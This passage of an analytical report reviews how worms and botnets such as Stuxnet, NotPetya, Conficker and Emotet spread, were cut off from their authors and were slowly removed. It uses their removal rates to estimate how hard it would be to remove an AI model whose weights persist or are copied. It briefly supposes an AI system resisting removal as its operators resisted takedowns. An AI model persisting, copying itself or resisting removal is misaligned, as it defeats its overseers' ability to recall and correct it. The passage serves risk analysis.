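A worm that spreads fast may even be easier to remove, because its spread is hard to hide. The Morris worm overloaded the machines it ran on and Slammer overloaded networks, so people noticed both and had an urgent reason to act. But Slammer's last copies survived for years on machines that presumably nobody was looking after. Owners who respond to an emergency remove a worm much faster than owners who never notice the emergency, and how long the last copies survive depends on the second group.

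All four worms also disappeared from a machine when it restarted, which made them easier to remove. A program that saves itself to disk and starts again with the machine does not have this weakness, and an AI model's weights are ordinarily stored as files on a disk. The removal times of these worms therefore probably underestimate how long it would take to remove software built to persist.

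## Stuxnet and NotPetya: state weapons that spread beyond their targets

Stuxnet was a worm built to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, Iran. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) cites interviews with unnamed officials who said that the United States and Israel had developed it and tested it on replica centrifuges. Morris had no way to stop his worm, but Stuxnet's developers wrote several limits into theirs, so it is a good test of whether careful design can contain self-propagating software. The developers largely succeeded in limiting damage elsewhere, but the worm still reached more than 155 countries.

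### The limits in the program

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in on a laptop or a USB drive. The centrifuges run under industrial controllers, small computers that engineers program from ordinary Windows machines. Stuxnet infected the Windows machines in order to reach the controllers. The security company Symantec took the worm apart in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) and found these limits:

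- **Target check.** The payload, the part that did the damage, acted only on one type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The payload then watched them run at the expected speeds for about 13 days before it interfered.
- **Drive cap.** Once a USB drive had infected three computers, Stuxnet deleted itself from the drive. An infected computer also stopped infecting new drives after 21 days.
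- **Stop date.** A copy that started after 24 June 2012 would exit without installing itself.

Stuxnet spread only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged files, whereas Code Red and Slammer tried random internet addresses.

Stuxnet's cap of three infections per USB drive was a weak limit on its spread. Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to one drive, which then infects three more computers. Starting from one computer, the tenth round alone would bring 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new infections. In practice, some of those computers would already have the worm, but an infected computer could also pass it to several drives, and no cap applied to local networks. To make the worm die out by itself, its developers would have had to keep the average below one new infection per infected computer, and it would then probably have died out before it reached Natanz.

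McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, describe an earlier version that somebody submitted to a public scanning service in November 2007. It spread only through project files for Siemens's engineering software, so it could not infect a computer without that software. The June 2009 version could spread in six ways. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who could carry the worm into the plant. If he is right, they removed their best limit on the worm's spread because it was keeping the worm from its target.

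### One infection out of ten did most of the spreading

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It could see only computers that contacted the worm's command servers, so it missed machines without an internet connection. It also missed new infections in Iran after 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. The true total was therefore higher. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) puts it at hundreds of thousands but doesn't explain the figure.

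Each copy of Stuxnet also carried a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used their logs to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky later named the organisations. Four were industrial companies, most of them specialists in automation, and the fifth was probably Kala Electric, which made centrifuges. According to an explanation quoted by Ars Technica, the attackers probably chose contractors with links to Natanz so that the contractors' employees would carry the worm inside.

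The ten initial infections spread to very different extents. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the traced infections, or about 8,300, all of which began with one computer at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. The other nine starting points average about 400 infections each. The attackers also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, but the worm hardly spread either time, even though the May version was almost identical to the March one.

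Kaspersky's explanation is that on 24 April 2010 the worm passed from Behpajooh to what was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had connections to dozens of other firms. Within two or three months it was on thousands of computers, some of them in Russia and Belarus. Two of the other companies did not pass it on, as far as the logs show. Symantec warns that it recovered only a small share of all samples, and too few from June 2009 for a fair comparison. But if the pattern is even roughly right, the size of the outbreak depended heavily on which companies did business with each other, and the code had no limit that accounted for this.

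### Did Stuxnet escape from Natanz?

Sanger gives the best-known account of how Stuxnet escaped. According to his sources, a new version entered Natanz in the summer of 2010 with a coding error that let it spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began to copy itself around the world. An official who briefed President Obama blamed a modification by the Israelis.

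Langner, who specialises in the security of industrial control systems, says this cannot be true. An infected controller held the payload but none of the code for spreading, so a laptop could not catch the worm from it. He thinks contractors carried it. Besides working for Natanz, they plugged their laptops into other clients' networks, where other contractors picked up the worm. Some of these companies linked distant offices through private connections over the internet, so the worm could reach a computer on another continent as if it were on the local network.

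Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens's programming tools, raised the same objection in an interview excerpted in *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012). One of Schneier's readers replied that the engineer's computer could have caught the worm from the plant's network instead of from a controller, in which case part of Sanger's story could still be true. Constantine answered that engineers isolate a computer from everything else while it is attached to a controller. He also claimed that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infections, and he admitted that he might have some details wrong.

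The logs are better evidence than either argument. In *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, Grooten (2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec concluded from them that every infection began outside Natanz. Journalist Kim Zetter's history of the worm, *Countdown to Zero Day*, published the same week, also describes it travelling from the contractors towards the plant. The traced infections are only about an eighth of those Symantec counted, so a separate chain leading out of Natanz is possible, but nobody has documented one. The dates don't fit Sanger's account well either, because he places the faulty update in the summer, and the version that did most of the spreading dates from March.

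That version was the first to exploit a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, so a computer could be infected as soon as somebody looked at the contents of a USB drive. Sanger's officials may have had this change in mind when they described a faulty modification, but it worked as designed, and the worm needed no error to travel from one contractor to the next.

The code can't show whether Stuxnet's authors expected it to spread so far. The Langner Group suspected in 2012 that one of Sanger's sources was blaming somebody else for a side effect that nobody had anticipated. A year later Langner argued that the attackers clearly had anticipated it, since the worm sent the name and address of each infected computer to their servers. Kaspersky still attributes the spread to "certain errors or design flaws". Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order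 to reach an isolated target.

### The limits that held

Stuxnet's target check worked, in that there is no confirmed case of the worm physically damaging equipment outside Iran, although thousands of companies had to clean their computers. Few sites would have had the right controllers driving as many of the right converters at the speeds the worm checked for. Inside Iran, officials cited by Sanger said the worm disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. Langner is more cautious and points out that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, so the breakdowns that inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

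The stop date also seems to have held, but it relies on the clock of the infected computer, which may be wrong. Authors who want to continue can also release a new version with a later date. Version 0.5 was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, but the authors compiled its successor on 22 June, and the later versions could spread until 2012. A stop date for an AI system would have a further weakness, because it has to be in the software that runs the model, and anyone who copies the weights can run them with software that has no date.

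It is less clear that Stuxnet's authors could have stopped it early. Sanger reports that within days of the news Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" He may have meant the whole sabotage programme, and he let it continue. Langner argues that the attackers had no technical way to call off the attack, because the worm could not disable code it had already placed on a controller. Only the plant's engineers could do that, by reloading the controllers from clean computers.

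Stuxnet's authors could probably have removed many of the Windows copies that were online, though there is no sign that they tried. Symantec found that the worm included an uninstall routine and that the command servers could make an infected computer run any program. Copies without an internet connection would have received a removal command only if an updated copy reached their local network. The authors soon lost the ability to send commands because defenders redirected the addresses of the command servers, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to them.

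Version 0.5 was even harder for its authors to reach. It stopped contacting its servers on 11 January 2009 but kept spreading until July, so for almost six months they had no direct way to send it orders. McDonald and colleagues explain that the worm had to work on networks with no internet connection, so its designers made it autonomous and gave themselves little control over it. An author who builds a program to run where no orders can reach it also gives up the ability to recall it.

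Stuxnet's creators failed to keep the worm local and secret. Once security companies had copies, they published its methods for anyone to study, and a stop date could not make those methods secret again.

### NotPetya

NotPetya spread in a similar way to Stuxnet, but it did not check for a particular target and destroyed data on whatever computers it reached. On 27 June 2017, attackers who had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes, sent the malware out as a software update. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers could not have worked out how to unlock the disks of victims who paid, because the code that victims were told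 to send to identify themselves was random.

Once NotPetya had infected one machine in an office, it spread to others in two ways. It exploited a Windows vulnerability that the WannaCry worm had used the month before and that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from the infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines. One unpatched computer could therefore bring down an office full of patched ones.

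Like Stuxnet, NotPetya looked for machines on the local network rather than trying random internet addresses. It still spread beyond Ukraine, as Stuxnet had spread beyond Iran. International companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere, and the malware followed those connections. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia. It is unknown whether the attackers wanted damage abroad or didn't care.

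The program's one check was for a particular file in the Windows folder. It exited if the file was there, so an administrator could protect a machine by creating the file. The administrator had to do this on each machine in advance, and it did not stop copies that were already running.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. Greenberg also listed losses at six large companies, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, which total about $2.3 billion. Nobody has publicly itemised the other three quarters of the estimate, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

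Despite the damage it caused, NotPetya is weak evidence that released software is hard to remove. It usually restarted an infected machine within about an hour and then locked the disk, which stopped that copy from spreading. Its removal rate was therefore very high, like Witty's, and the outbreak lasted only as long as the malware kept finding new machines. Few live copies remained during the following weeks, while the companies rebuilt their systems.

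### Twenty years unnoticed

Victims noticed NotPetya at once. The sabotage program fast16 was much harder to notice, because it tampered with software for high-precision calculations so that the results came out wrong. The security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) dates it to 2005, which makes it older than any known copy of Stuxnet.

Fast16 spread by itself through shared folders with weak passwords, according to SC Media's *Fast16 malware*. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who wrote SentinelOne's report, think the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's computer would then presumably have got the same wrong answer. Spreading through shared folders would suit a program meant for a single site, but there is no public count of the machines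 Fast16 reached.

infosecge's *fast16* gives the date stamped on the program as 30 August 2005 and adds that a copy had been on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, since 2016. If both dates are right, the program went without a public analysis for more than 20 years, and for about half of that time any researcher could have examined it. The name was public too. It appears, as SecurityWeek notes, in the hacking tools of the US National Security Agency that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked, and SentinelOne found signs that the program may be American. The 2005 date is less certain than the 2016 one because authors can fake such stamps. Most of those in Stuxnet 0.5 point to about 2001, and McDonald and colleagues consider them unreliable.

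Stuxnet 0.5 had a similar history. At the time, no antivirus company recognised the copy submitted in 2007, and Langner doubts that anyone would have done so without the much more conspicuous later versions. Tight limits on how far a program spreads make it harder to find, so any count of known cases over-represents programs that spread widely.

The driver at the centre of fast16 was made for versions of Windows older than Windows 7, which came out in 2009. Most of the computers that could run it have since been scrapped, so fast16 probably died out, or nearly died out, without anyone trying to remove it.

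### Scoring the three cases

| Entry | Stuxnet (2009–10 versions) | NotPetya (2017) | fast16 (about 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended spread | Iranian contractors and Natanz; no number | Ukrainian businesses at least; no number | Probably whole facilities; no number |
| Authors' means of recall | Stop date; orders to copies that were online; nothing for infected controllers | None known | Unknown |
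| Peak size | Unknown; about 100,000 counted by late September 2010 | Unknown; tens of thousands of machines rebuilt at one company | Unknown |
| Time to neutralisation | Orders cut off about two months after discovery; spread ended two years after discovery | No figure; most copies disabled their own machines within about an hour | Unknown |
| Time to 90% and 99% removal | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
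| Residual population | No figure; inactive files remained | No figure | Unknown; probably close to none |
| Harm after neutralisation | None confirmed | Weeks of rebuilding | Unknown |
| Quality of the count | Fair; missed computers that were offline | Poor; company statements | No count |

Stuxnet is hard to score because its stop date disabled the program without deleting it. After 24 June 2012, its files were still on hard disks, on USB drives and in engineers' project archives, but a copy that started on a computer with the correct date would exit. Those files don't count as a residual population because they are not running. A controller that nobody had reloaded is a possible exception, since the stop date did not remove Stuxnet's code from it.

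The remaining files are also harmless without anyone's continued effort. Someone who found one could change the stop date, which Symantec located in a block of settings separate from the main program, but the worm would still rely on flaws Microsoft began patching in 2010 and look for the equipment of one plant as it was at the time. The stop date is probably the closest that any large worm's creators have come to recalling it. It took effect three years after Stuxnet's creators released the first of these versions, and it worked only because they had put it in before they lost control.

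## Conficker: measuring how slowly a worm is cleaned up

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, kept spreading after its authors had apparently abandoned it. Unlike Stuxnet, it had no date set by its authors on which it would stop spreading. Defenders took away the authors' control within about five months and then logged the infected machines for years. Those logs are therefore probably the best measurement of how quickly owners remove a worm that nobody is maintaining. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of them takes about ten years.

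### How Conficker spread and took orders

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. Four weeks later Conficker began to exploit it. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) reports on traffic to a large block of mostly unused internet addresses. The number of addresses probing for the flaw each hour never exceeded 3,222 before 21 November, but reached almost 115,000 by that evening. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

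At the end of December, Conficker's creators released a second version, variant B, which could also infect patched computers by copying itself onto USB drives and trying more than 240 common passwords on other machines in the same network. It disabled antivirus programs and used so little processing power and bandwidth that owners had little reason to suspect an infection. The Morris worm, by contrast, was noticed because it overloaded its hosts.

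Most botnets of the time took orders from a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders could block. Conficker worked out new names every day. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the first two variants apart and found this procedure:

1. The infected machine asked a popular website, such as Google, for the date.
2. It fed the date into a formula that produced 250 domain names, each a string of random letters with an ending such as .com or .org. Every copy of the same variant got the same 250 names that day.
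3. Every two or three hours it tried the names, looking for a program to download.
4. It ran a program only if the file carried the authors' digital signature, which nobody could forge without their secret key.

Conficker's creators could run the formula in advance and register a single domain name, whereas defenders had to block all 250. The signature on updates prevented both rival criminals and defenders from taking over the botnet. Anyone who held one of the names could count the machines that contacted it, but could not use Conficker's update system to make them delete the worm.

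### Blocking 250 names a day, then 50,000

Researchers soon worked out the formula and began registering the domain names before the worm's authors could. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one company, Support Intelligence, was registering about 500 a day at its own expense. This was not sustainable. A few months earlier, the security company FireEye had tried the same thing against a spam botnet called Srizbi, but it could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks.

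In February 2009 Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run the main domain endings formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, waived its fees. The group pointed the domain names the worm used at sinkholes, servers that logged each infected machine when it connected.

The worm's authors responded within weeks. Variant C generated 50,000 names a day across 110 endings, most of them national ones such as .in for India, and each machine tried 500 of them. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other without using a domain name. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in over 100 countries to help, and some refused to block names without a court order.

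Blocking works only if defenders almost never make a mistake. If they blocked each domain name with 99.99% reliability, they would miss one of variant A's names about every 40 days, but five of variant C's every day. Each machine infected with C tries only 1% of the day's names, so each missed name would reach only 1% of the infected machines that day, but those machines could then update others.

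The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members of the working group, records that some machines upgraded to variant C on 5 March. More upgraded on 10 and 17 March, when the working group failed to register two domain names (another passage says three). The report puts the total at nearly a million machines and attributes the failures to human error, including mistakes in generating the lists of names. Most members were volunteers with other jobs. According to CAIDA, the number of machines using variant C's direct connections peaked on 17 March, the day of the second failure.

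The press expected a disaster on 1 April, when variant C would start using its 50,000 domain names. The group blocked them all and nothing happened. A week later the worm's authors used the direct connections to distribute variant E, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 for the fake product. Variant E deleted itself on 3 May, leaving variant C behind. The authors could therefore make at least part of their software delete itself on schedule, and they could presumably have removed variant C the same way.

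That was the last order anyone is known to have sent to Conficker. By the test of six months without a successful order, defenders had neutralised it about five months after its discovery. But this was only what Dowdle calls control, because the group had to keep taking new domain names every day. In 2010 the group was still blocking tens of thousands a day, and some national registries had said they would stop helping with variant C.

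Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had succeeded in keeping the botnet from its author. But they called remediation, the work of removing the worm from infected machines, an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". At least five million machines still had the worm. José Nazario, who led the remediation work, said in Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that "we can't patch our way out of this". Members had considered mailing out millions of CDs that would bundle a removal program with songs and game demos. Piscitello notes that the group could offer people removal tools but had no power to make them use any.

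### Counting machines by their addresses

A sinkhole log records addresses, and it is difficult to tell how many machines they represent. By late January 2009, Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million addresses with variant A and 6.7 million with variant B since the outbreak began. In early February, however, fewer than 1 million addresses with variant A and fewer than 3 million with variant B were active. They concluded that press estimates of up to 15 million machines were probably too high.

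Different methods also find different machines. For 25 January 2009, Aben compared the 1.51 million addresses that a sinkhole had logged with the 1.27 million that had probed the unused addresses he monitored. Only 580,722 appeared in both sets, so the sinkhole had caught 46% of the addresses that the other method found. If it also caught 46% of all infected addresses, the total was 1.51 million / 0.46, or about 3.3 million. This estimate could be too high, because other programs did some of the probing, or too low, because both methods would tend to miss machines that made few connections.

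Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how fast Conficker infections declined instead of estimating their total number. They used the Conficker Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs for 2013 alone contain about 120 million IP addresses, far more than the number of infected machines, because many internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses. A German customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected machine could appear as seven over a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months.

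The researchers counted the different addresses seen in each hour and took the average, since few machines change address within an hour. This count misses machines that are switched off. But if a third of infected machines are on in a typical hour, a fall from 900,000 machines to 600,000 appears in the log as a fall from 300,000 to 200,000. The proportion is the same, so the hourly count gives the right rate of decline even though its total is too low.

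The sinkholes also sometimes broke down, once for several weeks, and these outages looked like sudden drops in infections. Asghari and colleagues compared each weekly figure with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% furthest from it. They analysed 62 countries and left out India, where many customers of one provider can share an address. This is a significant gap because India had some of the largest numbers of infections.

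### The decay model

The usual models of an epidemic did not suit nearly six years of data. The simplest one assumes that a cleaned machine never catches the worm again, which was untrue of Conficker, and in some countries different combinations of settings fitted the data equally well. Asghari and colleagues used a simpler description in two parts. Before the peak, the number of infected machines follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as the worm runs out of targets:

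machines(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*g*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *g* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the rise. From the peak onwards, the number shrinks by a constant fraction each week:

machines(*t*) = *H* · exp(−γ(*t* − *t*P))

*H* is the number at the peak, *t*P is the week of the peak and γ (gamma) is the decay rate. A country with 100,000 infected machines at its peak and a γ of 0.009 per week would have 100,000 × exp(−0.009 × 52), or about 63,000, a year later.

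The fitted curves explained at least 95% of the variation over time in every country. The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 per week, a decline of 37% a year. Slow countries had a γ of about 0.005, a decline of 23% a year, while the fastest had declines of over 50% a year. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

In most countries, infections did not peak until around the end of 2010. By then every relevant patch had been out for almost two years, and the worm's authors had sent no orders for about 20 months. Infections kept growing because the worm could spread without orders. Neutralising it had stopped its authors from using the infected machines, but those machines could still infect others.

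For the same reason, γ corresponds to the removal rate minus the rate of new infections (*r* − *b* in the arithmetic of spread at the start), not to the rate at which owners cleaned their machines. Owners may have been cleaning machines much faster than 37% a year while new infections replaced most of the machines removed.

Variant C provides some evidence for this, because The Rendon Group's list of variants gives no way for it to infect new machines. Variant C fell by about 3% a week, from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. That rate is more than three times the median γ. Over the same months, the number of machines with variants A and B levelled off. New infections with A and B are the obvious explanation for the difference, though the fake antivirus software may also have alerted some owners of machines with variant C.

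### How long until it is gone?

If the decay rate stays constant, the half-life is ln 2 / γ. The time until only a fraction *f* remains is ln(1/*f*) / γ. For the median country:

- The half-life is 0.693 / 0.009 = 77 weeks, or about a year and a half.
- Removing 99% takes ln(100) / 0.009 = 4.605 / 0.009 = 512 weeks, or almost ten years.
- Going from a million machines to one takes ln(1,000,000) / 0.009 = 13.8 / 0.009 = 1,535 weeks, or about 30 years.

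The same sums for slow and fast countries give a wide range:

| | Slow country | Median country | Fast country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ, per week | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0133 |
| Decline per year | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| Half-life | 139 weeks | 77 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 90% removal | 8.9 years | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% removal | 17.7 years | 9.8 years | 6.6 years |
| From a million machines to one | 53 years | 30 years | 20 years |

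These times start at the peak, so anyone counting from the worm's release should add about two years.

The later rows are extrapolations. The data cover less than four years after the typical peak, or about two and a half half-lives, while going from a million machines to one takes twenty half-lives. The estimate for 90% removal extends the trend only modestly, but the 30-year figure assumes that the trend continues for about eight times as long as anyone observed it.

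One reason to expect slower removal is that a mixed population doesn't shrink at a constant rate. Suppose half of the infected machines are in a slow country and half in a fast one. Removing 99% of them would take 15 years, because by then nearly all the machines still infected would be in the slow country. At a constant rate equal to the two countries' average γ, about 0.009, it would take just under ten years. Removal can also slow down within a country if, for example, people replace laptops more often than factory or hospital equipment.

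Other effects would speed up the decline. Old computers eventually break, newer versions of Windows no longer run programs automatically from USB drives, and each machine that leaves the network gives the worm one less target. As new infections become rarer, the net rate of decline should rise towards the removal rate. It is hard to tell which effects are stronger. The estimate of ten years for 99% removal seems reasonable as an order of magnitude, but the 30-year figure is best read as "decades".

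Researchers would also struggle to confirm that no infections remained, because a sinkhole cannot detect an infected machine that is offline or behind a firewall that blocks its connections to the sinkhole.

### National clean-up programmes made no visible difference

Asghari and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether national clean-up programmes helped. Germany's, for example, identified infected customers, told them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. The researchers used a standard rank-based test to compare decay rates in countries with and without such programmes. The *p*-value was 0.54, meaning that if programmes made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 54% of the time.

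The programmes at least targeted the right networks. In 2010, 89% of Germany's infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers had received the Conficker data. Perhaps the providers did not act on it.

However, this is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. A list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development includes only six countries with active programmes in late 2011, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Staff in Germany also said much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010, so that work would not show up as a faster decline afterwards. Finland, which has notified owners since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. Its success may have come from preventing infections, which a comparison of decay rates would miss.

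Wealth and software piracy were much better predictors of how many machines caught the worm. At the peak, infections ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others. Countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per user of a vulnerable version of Windows as countries with low piracy, other things equal. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies often turn off updates for fear that Microsoft will disable their software. But this analysis concerned the height of the peak, not the speed of clean-up, and a high peak did not always mean a slow clean-up. Belarus had an above-average peak and the fastest decline of all.

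Asghari and colleagues also compared Conficker's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly. If owners of infected machines had replaced them as often as everyone else did, the worm should have disappeared at least as fast as the old versions of Windows, even if nobody had removed it deliberately. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because XP's market share also falls when people buy additional computers and keep their old ones. Still, it suggests that the infected machines were disproportionately ones that nobody was looking after.

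### Counts since 2014

The September 2014 figure of nearly a million infected machines appears to be the latest worldwide count with a published method. This total is less certain than the rate of decline. If it comes from hourly counts, it leaves out machines that were switched off. But it fits other estimates reasonably well. If the number of infected machines shrank at the median rate from the end of 2010 to September 2014, 17% of the peak would remain, which implies a peak of a little under 6 million. Dark Reading (2012) gives 6.5 million when the Working Group shut down the command channel.

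Most later figures count detections rather than infected machines. A security program records a detection when it finds a copy of the worm, often while blocking it. One infected USB drive can cause hundreds of detections on machines that never catch the worm, while an infected machine with no antivirus program causes none. Dark Reading reports Microsoft figures of 220 million detections in two and a half years but 1.7 million infected machines at the end of 2011, or about 130 detections per machine.

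People easily confuse detections with infections. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 2,564,618 detections for 2012. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017) reported the same number as "successful infections" in 2017, getting both the year and the unit wrong. Trend Micro's figure for 2017 was more than 20,000 detections a month.

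Detections are an unreliable guide even to the trend in infections. Trend Micro's detections fell by 69% between the first and last quarters of 2013, while infections in the median country would have fallen by about 30%. Its detections then stayed roughly level through 2016 and 2017. The antivirus company Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 detections a month in 2020, according to *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. The two companies have different customers, so this figure doesn't mean that the worm had grown since 2017.

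Hong Kong's official incident response centre, HKCERT, counts infected IP addresses, which give a rough measure of how many machines remain infected. It found 565 addresses with Conficker in the first quarter of 2019, more than ten years after the worm's release (HKCERT, 2019). Conficker was still the third most common botnet in the territory.

If infections have declined at the median rate since September 2014, the number of infected machines would have fallen from a million to about 60,000 by September 2020 and to about 3,000 by the end of 2026. At the slow countries' rate, about 40,000 would still be infected in 2026. No detection count can confirm or rule out these figures.

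The recording sheet for Conficker has fewer gaps than those for the earlier worms:

| Entry | Conficker (2008) |
|---|---|
| Intended spread | Apparently as wide as possible, though variant A avoided Ukraine; no number |
| Authors' means of recall | Signed updates through generated names, later also between machines; never used to remove the whole worm |
| Peak size | Disputed; probably about 6 million, around the end of 2010 |
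| Time to neutralisation | About five months from discovery to the last known order |
| Time to 90% and 99% removal | Not observed; about 5 and 10 years from the peak at the median rate |
| Residual population | Nearly a million in September 2014 |
| Harm after neutralisation | Continued spread and clean-up costs; no known attack |
| Quality of the count | Good for the rate of decline, fair for totals |

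### Why the clean-up stalled

The people trying to remove Conficker mostly had no way to contact the owners of infected machines. A sinkhole log shows an address, and usually only the internet provider knows whose it is. The Working Group contacted providers through its members' personal connections, which several members considered a weakness. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that they did notify customers, some of whom repeatedly ignored the messages. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from sending a removal tool, so they had to direct customers to various websites. Variant C blocked access to many security sites, so some customers who followed the advice would have been unable to load the page.

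Some infected machines had no one paying attention to them. Conficker infected computers attached to hospital equipment, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the machines that stayed infected may be forgotten devices built into other machines. In a blog post quoted by Dark Reading, Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle wrote that companies with unpatched computers probably didn't know those computers were on their networks.

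Cleaned machines often became infected again. People saved their files to a USB drive, removed the worm, then plugged the drive back in and reinfected the machine. An office administrator who logged in to an infected computer to clean it could spread the worm, because Conficker used the administrator's password to get into other machines on the network. Microsoft found that 92% of the infections it studied came through weak or stolen passwords and 8% through the flaw it had patched in 2008. This helps explain why the patch did not end the outbreak. To get rid of the worm, a company had to clean all of its computers and drives at about the same time and change its passwords.

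There was also little urgency once the botnet had stopped receiving commands. The worm did no obvious damage to the machines it infected, and cleaning them cost internet providers money. One Working Group member pointed out that some companies are paid to clean up particular providers' networks, but nobody pays for cleaning up the internet as a whole. Neutralising the worm may therefore have slowed its removal, but nobody can measure this effect because there is no comparable worm that defenders left under its authors' control.

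Asghari and colleagues argue that providers were wrong to ignore a neutralised worm, because a machine that has one infection is likely to have others. They compared six weeks of Conficker addresses from late 2014 with those of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal money. About 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker log, or 6% when they compared the logs day by day. That is far more than chance would produce, since each program had infected only a small share of internet users. But a provider working through the much longer Conficker list would have found GameOver Zeus, the more dangerous program, at only about one in 42 addresses (284,000 of 12 million).

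## Botnets that return after their servers are seized

Conficker's authors sent no known orders after the spring of 2009, but the criminals behind the GameOver Zeus and Emotet botnets kept going after police seized their servers, in 2014 and 2021 respectively. A new version of each botnet appeared within ten months. These are the nearest past cases to an AI system that would respond to attempts to remove it, because human operators were fighting back. In both cases the operators lost the machines they had infected and started again on others.

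News reports say that a botnet has "returned" when any of three things has happened:

- Survival: the same copies are still running on the same machines, as Conficker's were.
- Rebuilding: the operator has lost the old machines and infected new ones.
- Reuse: other people have taken the code and built botnets of their own.

Only some botnets propagate themselves. Mirai did when it infected cameras and home routers in 2016, because each infected device searched for others. GameOver Zeus usually arrived in spam sent by a different botnet. Emotet fell in between, since infected computers sent the spam that infected others, but somebody still had to open an attachment or follow a link. BADBOX 2.0 came preinstalled on cheap Android devices.

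We can learn little about *b*, the rate of new infections, from the botnets that needed help to spread, because that rate depended on how much spam the operators sent or how many devices shops sold. But these botnets show how fast owners clean their machines and what operators do after defenders cut them off.

### What defenders have to seize

In the simplest design, a central command channel, every infected machine contacts the same few servers, so defenders need to seize only those servers or their domain names. Operators protect the servers by putting relays in front of them. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) reports more than 300 Emotet relays in one month of 2019, up to 80% of them infected computers belonging to ordinary users. A relay lasted 38 days on average, so blocking one did the operators little harm, and police had to reach the servers behind the relays.

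With generated domains, the method Conficker used, defenders have to block or register every new name for as long as any infected machines remain.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and gets its orders from them. Defenders have no central server to seize, so they have to change the lists. They imitate an infected machine and get the others to replace their entries with the address of a sinkhole, a server the defenders control. If they succeed, each list contains only the sinkhole's address.

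### How well machine-to-machine botnets resist

In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues examined 12 variants of peer-to-peer malware and measured the 11 botnets of this type that were active in November 2012. These botnets belonged to four families: Kelihos, ZeroAccess, Sality and the version of Zeus later known as GameOver Zeus.

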